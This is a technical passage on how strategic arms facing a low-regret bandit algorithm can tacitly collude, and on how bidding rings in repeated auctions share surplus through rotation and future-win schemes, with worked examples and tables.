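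The theorem requires a regret bound that holds with probability at least $1 - 1/T^2$, a $\delta$ of at least $\sqrt{T \log T}$, and at most $T^{1/3}/\log T$ arms. It also requires the two best means to lie within $\mu_1/K$ of each other. The limit on the number of arms allows seven in a game of a million rounds and 48 in a game of a billion. Under these conditions, the principal's revenue and the possible gain from cheating are both of order $\sqrt{KT\delta}$, so both rise somewhat with the number of arms.

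### How many rounds the arms need

"Grows more slowly than $T$" describes what happens as the game gets longer. Someone judging an actual market needs to know how large $\sqrt{T\delta}$ is after a given number of rounds.

The theorem requires $\delta$ to be at least $\sqrt{T \log T}$. An algorithm with lower regret also meets this bound, so the theorem would still apply, but the figures would not improve. No algorithm can guarantee much lower regret. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, prove that for every bandit algorithm there is a series of payments on which its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT \log(1/\rho)}$ with probability at least $\rho/2$. With $\rho = 1/T^2$, this is of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$.

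Known algorithms have larger regret bounds. For EXP3.P, the variant of EXP3 that controls regret with high probability, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a bound of $5.15\sqrt{TK \ln(K/\rho)}$. With two arms and $\rho = 1/T^2$, this is about ten times $\sqrt{T \log T}$. The table shows what the two values of $\delta$ imply for two arms.

| Rounds | Regret bound $\delta$ | Principal's revenue, at most | $B$ | Largest share an arm can take unpunished |
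|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,700 (theorem's minimum) | 6% of $T$ | 37% of $T$ | 68% |
| 1 million | 39,000 (EXP3.P) | 20% of $T$ | 118% of $T$ | 100% |
| 1 billion | 144,000 (theorem's minimum) | 1.2% of $T$ | 7% of $T$ | 54% |
| 1 billion | 1.5 million (EXP3.P) | 3.9% of $T$ | 23% of $T$ | 62% |

After a million rounds, the revenue limit already looks bad for the principal, but the threat meant to enforce equal shares is very weak. With the most favourable $\delta$, an arm can take 68 per cent of the rounds before its rival reacts. With the guarantee for EXP3.P, $B$ is larger than the number of rounds, so the rival never reacts.

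An arm could exploit this. Suppose both arms earn 1 per pick, $\delta$ is 3,700, and the counts are level with 360,000 rounds to go. Arm 1 then offers 0.2 every time. Arm 2 offers at most 0.061, so the principal loses at least 0.139 each time it picks arm 2, and it can do so only about 57,000 times before its regret leaves the allowed band. Arm 1 therefore gets at least 303,000 of the remaining rounds, but its lead cannot reach the 366,000 that would make arm 2 retaliate. Over the whole game, arm 1 keeps at least 0.54 per round, compared with at most 0.5 under an equal split.

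The theorem permits this because its equilibrium is only approximate. The bound of $8\sqrt{T\delta} + \delta$ on the gain from cheating is 49 per cent of $T$ after a million rounds, almost as much as an arm's entire income, and just under 10 per cent after a billion. The revenue share and the relative size of $B$ both shrink roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

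A firm that hires a contractor every day would need about 2,700 years to reach a million rounds, while a busy website that chooses an advertisement for each visitor might get there in a day. The result is directly relevant to automated markets with many small transactions. For a few hundred contracts, the theorem gives no useful guarantee to either the buyer or the arms. A buyer in a slower market is not necessarily safe, because the constants come from a proof that has to cover every low-regret algorithm and every sequence of random outcomes, and arms facing a particular algorithm may be able to hold their shares much closer together.

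### Arms that pool information over a network

In a 2024 paper, Ben Yahmed and colleagues simulated a version of the $K$-arm strategy. Each arm tracks its own standing with the principal's algorithm, rather than the public record of picks, and exchanges messages with its neighbours in a network. For EXP3.P, an arm's standing is the exponential of its estimated total payments.

Before choosing its offer, every arm repeatedly replaces its figure with a weighted average of its own figure and its neighbours'. If the network connects all the arms, the figures converge on the group average, and the disagreement shrinks by a constant factor with each exchange. An arm that knows its own figure and the group average can calculate its chance of being picked. It then offers $\theta(1 - p)$, as before. It starts paying its full value if it has been picked fewer than $t/K - B$ times after $t$ rounds,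 so it needs only its own count and the number of rounds to decide when to switch.

The simulation used 10 arms, 500,000 rounds and an adapted version of EXP3.P. Each arm earned either 0 or 1 when picked. Seven arms had a mean of 0.4, and the other three had means of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The arms exchanged messages 50 times per round over a random network. They were picked roughly equally often, whereas EXP3.P would normally have favoured the best arm. The principal received 105,169 in total.

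Competition would have earned the principal about 425,000, based on the second-highest mean of 0.85, so it lost about three quarters of its revenue. Ten arms with equal shares earn about 267,500 in total over 500,000 rounds, and they still paid the principal 39 per cent of that. An arm with a mean of 0.4 paid more than half of its earnings.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues find that the revenue is below $\sqrt{KT\delta}$, which is 117,838 for their value of $\delta$, and take this as support for their claim. However, $\sqrt{KT\delta}$ equals $\theta T$, and an arm that offers $\theta(1-p)$ can never pay more than $\theta$ per round, so the revenue could not have exceeded 117,838 whatever the principal did. The equal pick counts are more informative because they could have been unequal.

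The simulation also provides no evidence about the threat of punishment. $B$ is about 825,000 in this game, more than the total number of rounds, so no arm could have started punishing another. For ten arms with $\delta = \sqrt{T \log T}$, the trigger could first take effect after about 60 billion rounds. Ten arms are also more than the theory allows, because the limit of $T^{1/3}/\log T$ is about six for 500,000 rounds. The simulation shows that arms can balance their shares if they all cooperate, but not whether any of them would have done better by cheating.

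The same gap affects the messages. An arm could lie to its neighbours to distort their offers. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that a lie either leaves the pick counts unchanged, and so gains nothing, or changes them enough to set off the punishment. But a lie that shifts picks by less than $B$ changes the counts without setting off the punishment. In theory, such a lie gains an amount of order $\sqrt{KT\delta}$, which fits within the slack of the equilibrium, but in their simulation every possible lie would have gone unpunished.

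Another difficulty is that the arms seem to have paid the principal even in rounds when they earned 0 and had nothing to pass on. With equal shares and a payment in every round, the principal would receive $\theta(1 - 1/K)T$, or about 106,000, which is within 1 per cent of its actual revenue. If the arms had paid only when they earned something, it would have received about half as much. The model in the 2024 paper allows such payments because an arm can report any value. In the 2025 paper on debt-free reporting, however, Ben Yahmed and colleagues forbid an arm to pass on more than it earned. They give the example of an e-commerce platform, which can conceal a sale but cannot invent one.

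Under that rule, the strategy would need adjusting. An arm with a mean of 0.4 would pay in only 40 per cent of its rounds and one with a mean of 0.9 in 90 per cent, so a low-regret principal would drift towards the better arms and the shares would become unequal. The weaker arm could compensate by paying more when it earns something. At an equal share, it would have to pay about 0.53 out of each 1 it earns to average 0.21 per pick. It could afford that, but neither group analyses this strategy, and the payments would be more erratic.

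Ben Yahmed and colleagues write that the arms in the earlier work need full information, and they present the network as a way around this limitation. This is only partly true of the tacit model, where the arms need the record of picks and the principal's algorithm but never see one another's payments. With the network, the arms no longer need the record of picks, but they still need the algorithm to turn the average into a probability. They must also communicate constantly, which the tacit model does not require.

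### What the theorem leaves open

The arms need to know the algorithm, which is a serious restriction in practice. Braverman and colleagues describe this kind of collusion as mechanism-dependent. If the arms miscalculate the chance of each pick, the wrong arm may pay, or the right arm may pay at the wrong time, and the proof's limit on the lead no longer holds.

Suppliers who can see sales figures and one another's prices may be able to enforce equal shares without simulating the buyer's algorithm. Watt and Aybas (2021), in *A bandit model of bilateral trade with two-sided learning*, describe a scheme for sellers who announce prices to a low-regret buyer. The sellers hold their prices fixed for a while and then compare sales. A seller with clearly more than an equal share raises its price. If the buyer buys nothing too often, all the sellers lower their prices. If any seller departs from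 the scheme, they all switch permanently to the lowest price above cost. Watt and Aybas presented the scheme in a seminar with numerical examples and left the formal proofs for later work.

The simulations also include sellers who each learn a good price without following a common scheme. The buyer did quite well against these sellers, because the one with the most valuable product lowered its price to sell more often. Low regret by the buyer thus makes collusion possible, but whether it happens depends on what the sellers are trying to do.

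The theorem has the same limit, since it shows that one bad equilibrium exists but not that the arms will reach it. By contrast, Braverman and colleagues' guarantee for their alternative selection rule covers every approximate equilibrium in which the arms could gain only a small amount, relative to $T$, by deviating.

Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, consider this a general problem with such games because players can support a wide range of behaviour by threatening one another, so the existence of an equilibrium predicts little by itself. They study a related game in which a principal repeatedly hires one of several agents under a contract that rewards good results. They prove that this game always has an equilibrium without threats, in which no agent's effort depends on what the others did earlier. They then consider a principal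 that uses a monotone low-regret algorithm, where monotone means that a better result in one round never reduces an agent's chance of later work. In any equilibrium without threats, this principal does at least about as well as if it had guaranteed the best agent the contract for the whole game. Competition for future rounds makes the agents work at least as hard as they would with a guarantee.

The comparison only partly reassures the principal in the strategic-arms game. An agent with a guaranteed contract still has a reason to work because the contract pays it for good results, but an arm with guaranteed picks has no reason to pay anything. A principal that does as well as it would with a guarantee could therefore receive nothing. Collina and colleagues show that threats are not inevitable when suppliers compete over many rounds, but a buyer would need a separate argument to conclude that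 its own suppliers will compete.

It is also unclear whether the arms would carry out their threat. An arm that punishes its rival gives up its whole value in every remaining round, which leaves it no future income. A Nash equilibrium compares complete strategies from the start of the game, so it does not test whether an arm would do this. If both arms follow their strategies, the punishment almost never begins, and the income it would sacrifice hardly affects the comparison.

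A subgame perfect equilibrium is more demanding because each arm's plan must be its best choice from every point in the game onwards, including points the arms never expect to reach. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this stricter standard for the selection rule in their 2025 paper. The equal-split strategy does not meet it. Suppose arm 1 earns 1, arm 2 earns 0.8, and arm 1 has pulled too far ahead, so arm 2 begins to pay its full 0.8. If arm 1 then returns to the original strategy, it offers nothing while it is ahead, and the principal soon moves most of its picks to arm 2. Arm 2 could win nearly all of these rounds by offering 0.1 and keep 0.7 from each, but under the strategy it keeps nothing. If enough rounds remain, arm 2 eventually gets more than $B$ ahead, arm 1 starts paying its full value too, and neither keeps anything for the rest of the game.

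The threat is more believable if arm 1 fights back. When arm 1 offers slightly more than 0.8 in every round, arm 2 cannot earn a profit, so it loses nothing by continuing to offer 0.8. Arm 2 thus has a reason to keep punishing a rival that competes as hard as it can, but not one that has given in. Ivaldi and colleagues' condition for tacit collusion, that retaliation must be in the interest of those who carry it out, is therefore only partly met. The arms could make the threat more credible by ending the punishment once the counts were level again, but one would then have to show that a cheat still lost more from the shorter punishment than it had gained by cheating.

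## Third check: would the strongest arm accept its share?

The strategies for an equal split give every arm the same number of rounds. An arm that would win an open contest may earn more by competing than by taking its turn, in which case the threat of competition doesn't deter it. The other arms can then keep it in the arrangement only by letting it have more rounds, so they need a partition, a division into shares that may be unequal.

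### When an equal split is good enough

If $K$ arms share the rounds equally and pay almost nothing, arm 1 keeps its full value in one round out of $K$, or $\mu_1/K$ per round. If it breaks the arrangement, the others start paying their full values. Arm 1 can still win nearly every round by paying slightly more than the second-best arm earns, and it then keeps about $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ per round. It prefers the equal split if

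$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 \leq \frac{\mu_1}{K}$$

Braverman and colleagues' equal-split strategy requires this condition on the two best means. Only arm 1 has to pass such a test, because the other arms do better with any share than by competing. As Schneider (2018) explains in *Learning Algorithms in Strategic Environments*, they can earn almost nothing once the punishment begins, since they would have to outbid arm 1's full value.

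The condition becomes stricter as the number of arms grows. The second-best mean must be at least 50 per cent of the best with two arms, 80 per cent with five, and 90 per cent with ten. If the best arm, arm 1, is worth 1 and the runner-up is worth 0.8, arm 1 earns about 0.2 per round by competing. With two arms, the equal split gives it 0.5, so it earns more by colluding. With five arms, it earns 0.2 either way. With ten, the equal split gives it only 0.1, and it can double its income by competing.

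$K$ counts every arm, however weak. Suppose four arms worth 0.1 each join the arms worth 1 and 0.8. None of the four could win a contest, but an equal split among six arms would give arm 1 only 0.167 per round, less than the 0.2 it could get by competing. A buyer could upset an equal split by admitting weak suppliers if the existing suppliers insisted on equal shares for everyone.

A strong runner-up raises what the principal would collect under competition, but it also leaves arm 1 with less to gain from competing. With means of 1 and 0.95, arm 1 would keep only 0.05 per round by competing, so it could accept an equal split of the rounds among as many as 20 arms.

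The ten arms that Ben Yahmed and colleagues simulated meet the condition. Their two highest means are 0.9 and 0.85, so arm 1 would earn about 0.05 per round by competing and 0.09 from an equal split. The payments that balanced the shares came to about 0.21 per pick, which lowers arm 1's share to about 0.07, still more than it would earn by competing. If the second-best arm's mean had been 0.8, arm 1 could have made 0.1 per round by competing and should have left the arrangement.

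Watt and Aybas attach a similar condition to their scheme for sellers who announce prices. The condition compares what a seller makes by charging close to its product's full value in $1/K$ of the rounds with what the best seller could charge if its rivals cut their prices to the minimum. In their example, three products cost nothing to make and are worth 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 to the buyer on average. The best seller makes up to 0.5 per round from an equal split, but could charge only about 0.1 if its rivals gave their products away.

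### The smallest share the best arm will accept

The same comparison works for unequal shares. If arm 1 receives a share $s_1$ of the rounds and pays almost nothing, it keeps $s_1\mu_1$ per round. It accepts this if $s_1\mu_1 \geq \mu_1 - \mu_2$, which means

$$s_1 \geq 1 - \frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1}$$

| Second-best mean as a fraction of the best | Smallest share arm 1 will accept | Most arms that can split equally |
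|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | None |

Arm 1 will accept a division that leaves a fraction $\mu_2/\mu_1$ of the rounds to the other arms, who will accept any share. Some partition therefore passes the test whenever $\mu_2 > 0$, and a market that fails the equal-split condition may still allow an uneven division.

The arms cannot get round the test by devising a better punishment. Suppose arm 1 offers $\mu_2 + \varepsilon$ in every round, whatever the others do. If no arm can pass on more than it earns, the others pay at most $\mu_2$ per pick on average, so the principal loses at least $\varepsilon$ whenever it picks one of them. A regret bound of $\delta$ allows at most about $\delta/\varepsilon$ such picks. Arm 1 can therefore count on keeping roughly

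$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2 - \varepsilon)\left(T - \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

over the whole game. In a long game, it can choose a very small $\varepsilon$ and secure almost $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ per round.

In a shorter game, arm 1 can guarantee itself less and might have to accept a smaller share. With means of 1 and 0.8, a million rounds and a regret bound of 3,700, its best choice of $\varepsilon$ is about 0.027, which secures about 0.15 per round instead of 0.2. With a billion rounds and a bound of 144,000, it can secure 0.19 per round.

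The argument fails if arms can run up debts. A rival that earns only 0.8 per round could then threaten to pay 1 in every round, leaving arm 1 with almost nothing to gain from a contest, so arm 1 would accept practically any share. Schneider notes that collusion is generally easier when arms may pay more than they receive, and proves the collusion results for the harder case, in which they may not. Collusion is likewise easier for suppliers who can afford to sell at a loss for a long time, although a threat to do so is less believable than a threat to give up profit.

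When the test is applied to contractors, a contractor's value is what it would earn at the buyer's maximum price. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 100 for a job, and two contractors have costs of 40 and 52. Their values are 60 and 48, a ratio of 0.8, so the cheaper contractor will accept any share above 20 per cent. If the buyer lowers its maximum to 60, the values fall to 20 and 8 and the ratio to 0.4. The cheaper contractor now wants at least 60 per cent of the jobs, so it will no longer accept an equal split. The contractors' costs have not changed, but the difference between them is now a larger part of the profit available to share.

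### Two arms worth 1 and 0.3

With means of 1 and 0.3, arm 1 keeps 0.7 per round if the arms compete and only 0.5 under an equal split, so it would reject the equal split no matter how well the arms could enforce it. If they instead divide the rounds in proportion to their means, arm 1 gets $1/1.3$ of them, or about 77 per cent.

| Average per round | Arm 1 keeps | Arm 2 keeps | Principal collects | Total |
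|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arms compete | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Shares proportional to means | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.84 |

Both arms now do better than under competition. Arm 2 would prefer an equal split, but arm 1 would not agree to it, and arm 2 still earns 0.07 instead of the zero it would earn by competing.

The principal loses 0.30 per round, while the arms gain only about 0.14 between them. The rest is lost because the principal picks an arm worth 0.3 in almost a quarter of the rounds. Giving arm 1 a larger share would waste less. If arm 1 got 90 per cent of the rounds, the arms would earn 0.93 in total, of which arm 2 would get 0.03.

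### A strategy for unequal shares

Theorem 3.5 in the preprint by Braverman and colleagues shows that two arms can enforce the proportional division. The arms follow the equal-split strategy, except that they divide each arm's pick count $c_i$, and its chance $p_i$ of the next pick, by its mean $\mu_i$ before comparing them. Arm 1 offers the small payment $\theta$ only when $c_1/\mu_1 < c_2/\mu_2$ and $p_1/\mu_1 < p_2/\mu_2$, and starts paying its full value once $c_1/\mu_1$ has fallen more than $B$ below $c_2/\mu_2$. The value of $\theta$ is unchanged, while $B$ becomes $6\sqrt{T\delta}/\mu_2$.

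With means of 1 and 0.3, each pick adds 1 to arm 1's score and 3.33 to arm 2's. After 1,000 rounds, 769 picks for arm 1 and 231 for arm 2 give nearly equal scores of 769 and 770. If arm 1 had 800 picks and arm 2 had 200, the scores would be 800 and 667. Arm 2 would then pay $\theta$ when picked, unless it already had at least a 23 per cent chance of being picked next.

The proof follows the one for an equal split, except that it tracks the weighted sum $R_1/\mu_2 + R_2/\mu_1$ of the principal's two regrets. When arm 1 is ahead on score and arm 2 offers $\theta$, this sum increases by $\theta(p_1/\mu_1 - p_2/\mu_2)$ on average, so the regrets again stay within a band. $B$ is $1/\mu_2$ times as large as before because the band for $R_2$ is wider by up to a factor of $\mu_1/\mu_2$ and each of arm 2's picks adds more to its score.

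Arm 1 ends up with about $\mu_1/(\mu_1+\mu_2)$ of the rounds and keeps about $\mu_1^2/(\mu_1+\mu_2)$ per round. This is always more than it could make by competing, because

$$\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_1+\mu_2} - (\mu_1 - \mu_2) = \frac{\mu_2^2}{\mu_1+\mu_2}$$

The right-hand side is also what arm 2 earns. Proportional shares therefore make both arms better off than under competition by the same amount, about 0.07 per round when the means are 1 and 0.3.

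The possible gain from cheating and the principal's total revenue are both of order $\sqrt{T\delta}$, as they were for an equal split.

The theorem covers any two distributions whose values never fall below $\theta$, whatever the gap between their means. An arm that sometimes earns nothing therefore does not qualify, even if its mean is high.

Braverman and colleagues say the arms can achieve an arbitrary partition, but their proof constructs only the proportional one. The balancing argument does not depend on the weights being the arms' means, though. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the shares would stay near 90 and 10 per cent, and arm 1 would accept its 90 per cent if $\mu_2$ were at least a tenth of $\mu_1$. For two arms, the minimum-share test therefore seems to be the only real restriction on how they divide a long game.

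### What the arms need to know, and for how long

For an equal split, the arms only have to count picks, but for proportional shares they also have to agree on the ratio of their means. The model assumes that they know one another's distributions, but suppliers may have to guess. Suppose arm 1 thinks it is entitled to 80 per cent of the rounds and arm 2 thinks arm 1 should get 75 per cent. However the principal divides the rounds, at least one arm will fall short of its own target by 2.5 or more rounds in every hundred. In a long enough game, that arm will start the punishment although neither has tried to cheat.

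A less valuable second arm also makes the threat slower to take effect. In terms of picks, an arm can exceed its share by up to

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_1+\mu_2} \times 6\sqrt{T\delta}$$

before its rival reacts. With means of 1 and 0.3 and the smallest regret bound the theorem allows, this is 28 per cent of the rounds in a game of a million. Arm 1 could take every round unpunished. Arm 2 could take 51 per cent instead of 23, leaving arm 1 with 49 per cent, well below the 70 per cent that makes the arrangement worthwhile for it. An arm 1 that was paying attention would start competing long before the strategy told it to.

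After a billion rounds, the permitted excess has fallen to 5.5 per cent of the total, so Arm 1 is guaranteed at least 71 per cent, just above its minimum.

### Three or more arms

In their 2017 preprint, Braverman and colleagues leave open whether more than two arms can enforce an arbitrary partition, and Schneider still listed the question as open in 2018. The two later extensions, by Watt and Aybas in 2021 and Ben Yahmed and colleagues in 2024, consider only equal shares.

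Proportional shares fail the minimum-share test in many markets with more than two arms. Suppose arm 1 is worth 1 and four other arms are worth 0.6 each. Arm 1 would earn 0.40 per round by competing. Its proportional share is $1/3.4$, or 29 per cent, so it would earn only 0.29 by colluding. Adding more such rivals reduces that share but doesn't change what arm 1 would earn by competing.

When all of arm 1's rivals have the same mean, proportional shares work only if that mean is at least $(K-2)/(K-1)$ of arm 1's.

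| Number of arms | Rivals' mean needed for an equal split | Rivals' mean needed for proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the best | Any |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% |

With two arms, proportional shares remove the restriction altogether. With ten, they hardly help.

Other shares do pass the test. If the arm worth 1 gets 44 per cent of the rounds and the other four get 14 per cent each, arm 1 keeps 0.44 per round, more than the 0.40 it would earn by competing. The others keep 0.084 each instead of nothing. The arms then need a way to hold the principal to these shares, but the published strategies do not provide one.

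The equal-split rule for $K$ arms suggests a candidate. Let $s_1, \ldots, s_K$ be the target shares, and have arm $i$ offer

$$w_i = \theta\left(m - \frac{p_i}{s_i}\right)$$

where $m$ is the largest of the ratios $p_i/s_i$ in that round. The arm whose chance of being picked is highest relative to its target pays nothing, and the others pay more the further they are behind it. Suppose that, in the five-arm example, arm 1 has a 60 per cent chance of the next pick and the others have 10 per cent each. The ratios are 1.36 and 0.71. With $\theta = 0.05$, arm 1 offers nothing and each of the others offers about 0.03. Once every arm's chance equals its target, nobody pays.

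The algebra of the equal split carries over. If each regret is weighted by the arm's target share, the expected change in their sum in one round is

$$\theta\left(\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{s_i} - 1\right)$$

which is never negative, and is zero only when every chance matches its target. The regrets therefore stay within a band, as before. If two arms' counts, divided by their target shares, drift apart, the principal's regrets for those arms must drift apart too, so the band limits the imbalance. For fixed target shares, the limit is again of order $\sqrt{T\delta}$.

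The punishment would need adjusting too. In the equal-split strategy, only an arm that has fallen too far behind starts paying its full value. If that arm is one of the weakest, arm 1 can outbid it cheaply until the second-best arm also falls behind. All the arms see the same record of picks, so they could agree in advance to all start paying their full values as soon as any one falls too far behind. Arm 1 would then face the second-best arm immediately, and the minimum-share test would apply as it does with two arms.

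This sketch omits the constants and the treatment of random values that a full proof would need, but it suggests that the lack of a published strategy gives a buyer little protection. A buyer with five suppliers, one of them clearly better than the rest, can reasonably rule out an equal split. The buyer still has reason to be suspicious if the best supplier wins 44 per cent of the contracts, the others win about 14 per cent each, and nobody offers a discount.

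## When values change every round: rotation and credits

In the previous section, the strongest arm stays the strongest because its mean never changes. Its earnings may vary from round to round, but it learns what a round is worth only after the principal has picked it, so the arms cannot use this information to divide the rounds. In most auction models, each bidder draws a new value before every sale, knows that value when it bids and keeps it private. A dealer who badly wants this week's lot may have no use for next week's. If the members of a ring (a group of colluding bidders) take turns, a lot often goes to a member who values it less than another member. The ring would earn more by always letting the member with the highest value win, but then each member has a reason to exaggerate its value.

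### The most a one-off ring can do

*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compares two kinds of cartel. Members of a strong cartel can pay one another, and in effect auction the item a second time among themselves. Members of a weak cartel cannot make side payments, so the best they can do is submit identical bids and let chance decide who wins. Over a series of sales, bid rotation gives them the same average profit as a random tie-break.

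Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller sets no reserve price (minimum bid). In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, two competing bidders each bid half their value. The higher value averages 2/3, so the winner pays 1/3 and keeps 1/3 on average. Each bidder wins half the time, so it earns an average of 1/6 per sale. If the two bidders take turns winning and pay nothing, the winner's value averages 1/2, and each bidder earns 1/4 per sale. If the bidder with the higher value always won and paid nothing, each would earn 1/3.

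| Bidders' profit per sale | Two bidders, each | Two bidders, total | Ten bidders, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| They take turns | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The highest value always wins and pays nothing | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Rotation earns two bidders 75 per cent of the highest possible profit, but ten bidders only 55 per cent, since the bidder whose turn it is seldom has the highest value. Ten bidders still earn five and a half times what they would by competing, because competition leaves them so little profit.

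A one-off ring cannot simply ask its members for their values and pick the highest, because they would all claim to have a value of 1. A general formula for bidders' profits shows why no cleverer rule helps. Let $q(v)$ be a bidder's chance of winning when its value is $v$, let $F(v)$ be the probability that a value is below $v$, and let $f(v)$ be the density. As Mezzetti (2013), in *Foundations for Research in Collusive Conduct*, explains, when values are independent, a bidder's expected profit depends only on its chances of winning at each value, plus whatever a bidder with the lowest value earns. Without side payments, a bidder whose value is zero earns nothing. The average profit is then

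$$\int_0^1 q(v)\,\big(1-F(v)\big)\,dv = E\big[q(v)\,h(v)\big], \qquad h(v) = \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

In the example, $h(v) = 1 - v$, so the ring would profit most by giving the item to members with low values, but then a member with a high value would claim to have a low one. The chance $q$ therefore can't fall as $v$ rises, and the most profitable option left is to keep it constant by choosing the winner at random. In a ring of two that always picked the member with the higher value, $q(v) = v$ and each member would earn an average profit of 1/6. This is exactly what they earn by competing, because they would have to prove their values with real bids, and the seller would collect the money.

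*Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Aoyagi, 2003) restates the theorem with the condition it requires. Random selection is best if $h$ falls as the value rises. If $h$ rises, a ring without side payments can do no better than compete, because high values are rare but very large, and taking turns can give the lot to a dealer who values it less. Suppose two dealers each value a lot at 100 in one week out of ten and at nothing otherwise. When they compete, a dealer who wants the lot has no rival nine times out of ten and then pays almost nothing, so each dealer earns about 9 a week on average. By taking turns, each would earn only 5, so a seller in such a market has little reason to fear plain rotation.

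Rotation also needs patient bidders. In the example with values between 0 and 1, a bidder with a value close to 1 can gain almost 1 by bidding out of turn. If the other bidder then competes for good, the cheat loses the difference between 1/4 and 1/6 in every later sale. When the ring draws each winner by lot, the loss outweighs the gain if

$$\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 1$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor, so $\delta$ must be at least 12/13, or about 0.92. For ten bidders, the same calculation gives 0.96.

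### Paying with future wins

A ring that meets repeatedly can charge a winner in later sales instead of in cash. Aoyagi's scheme does this for two bidders who talk before each sale. Both report their values to a centre, which could be any go-between, and the centre tells them what to bid. With no reserve price, the scheme works as follows:

1. In a normal round, the centre tells the bidder with the higher report to bid the minimum and the other to stay out.
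2. After the sale, the centre decides at random whether to penalise the winner. The higher the winner's report, the likelier the penalty.
3. A penalised winner stands aside for a fixed number of rounds while the other bidder buys unopposed. Normal rounds then resume.
4. If either bidder disobeys an instruction, both compete in every later sale.

When values are uniform and the bidders are very patient, the equations imply that a bidder that wins with a report of $r$ must expect to stand aside for about $1.26r$ rounds. That is about one round for a report of 0.8 and about half a round for a report of 0.4.

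This charge makes honesty the best policy. Under the scheme, each bidder earns about 0.295 per round on average. A round in which one bidder stands aside gives that bidder nothing and gives the other 0.5. Now suppose a bidder with value $v$ considers raising its report slightly above $r$. This brings extra wins, each worth $v$, at two costs:

- In each extra win, the bidder has to expect the penalty itself, whereas its rival would have faced a similar one. Each penalty round then gives it 0 instead of 0.5, so $1.26r$ rounds cost about $0.63r$.
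- In the wins it would have had anyway, the higher report lengthens the expected penalty. This adds about $0.37r$.

The costs add up to $r$, so a bidder gains by raising its report up to its true value and loses by raising it further.

The bidders earn 89 per cent of the highest possible profit, compared with 75 per cent from rotation and 50 per cent from competition. By the same equations, one of them stands aside in about 46 per cent of rounds. They lose the remaining 11 per cent because the item then goes to the other bidder, regardless of who values it more.

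The rule in Vergote's *Collusion in repeated auctions* is simpler but earns the bidders less of this profit. In each round, one of the two bidders is favoured. With probability $\varphi$, the item goes to the bidder that claims the higher value, and otherwise it goes to the favoured bidder. A higher claim makes a bidder less likely to be favoured in the next round, and nothing else carries over.

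Because each charge has to fit into one round, the ring can rely on the claims only a fraction $\varphi$ of the time. To keep bidders honest, claiming the highest value instead of the lowest has to cost a bidder $\varphi \bar v$ in the next round, where $\bar v$ is the average value. Being the favoured bidder is worth $(1-\varphi)\bar v$, and a bidder's claim can change its chance of being favoured by at most one half, so the largest possible charge is $(1-\varphi)\bar v/2$. Setting this equal to $\varphi \bar v$ gives $\varphi = 1/3$. Very patient bidders therefore recover a third of the gap between rotation and the highest possible profit, whatever the distribution of values, provided that $h$ falls as the value rises. In the uniform example, they get 83 per cent of the maximum.

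### Rings that never talk

These schemes rely on conversation, as many real rings do. Aoyagi points out that the Japanese word for collusion in procurement auctions, *dangō*, literally means "to discuss". In 2001, the Japan Fair Trade Commission warned 928 firms in 33 cases of collusion over government contracts and reported that the firms had chosen the winner beforehand in every case.

Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz study how much bidders can gain by colluding without talking. In their model, values are private and independent, and after each sale the bidders learn who won but not what anyone bid. Patient bidders can earn more than they would under rotation by using future profits in place of payments to each other. They cannot extract the full surplus, but the shortfall shrinks as the ring grows, and a very large ring can take nearly all of it.

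*Bidding Rings in Repeated Auctions* (Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 1999), an earlier version of the paper, stressed that without transfers, private information rules out anything better than rotation, even if the cartel can enforce any agreement it likes. The later version shows that promises of future wins can loosen this limit even if the bidders never communicate. The final article appeared in 2004, and a two-page correction, *Corrigendum to "Tacit collusion in repeated auctions"* (Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 2004), followed in the journal's next issue. Mezzetti's 2013 lectures still cite the article for the finding that bidders can do better than rotation without communicating.

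A simplified example shows why a ring loses money when its members don't communicate. If bidders see only who won, winning must reduce the winner's future profit by the same amount however much it valued the item. Suppose the loser of this week's lot can have next week's unopposed, which is worth 0.5 on average. A bidder with a value of 0.3 would then rather lose this week. But bidders with values of 0.9 and 0.7 would both rather win, and because each would give up the same 0.5, that loss doesn't determine which of them should. In an open ascending auction, the bidder with the lower value would keep bidding up to 0.2, the amount by which its value exceeds the 0.5 it would give up. The seller would collect 0.2 instead of the 0.7 that competition would bring.

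A fixed charge works better in a large ring because the winners' values differ less. The highest of two values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The highest of ten averages 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a charge that suits one winner suits nearly all of them. A large ring also loses little by making recent winners stand aside. If one of ten bidders sits out, the highest value among the other nine still averages 0.90.

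Hoerner and Jamison show that firms that see only their own wins can come close to the highest joint profit. This seems to conflict with the limit on silent rings, whose members have more information. Mezzetti notes that Hoerner and Jamison's firms use review strategies, in which each firm judges a rival's conduct over a long stretch of play. The limit must therefore depend on the model's details or the type of strategy, as well as on what the bidders can see.

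Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions*, constructs another silent scheme for two bidders, which also earns more than rotation and needs neither side payments nor a public random draw. The loser of the current sale decides who will win the next, so a bidder can pass up a turn when it has little use for the item rather than follow a fixed order. All these schemes require bidders to be able to tell one another apart. In *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions*, they can do this only after someone has won.

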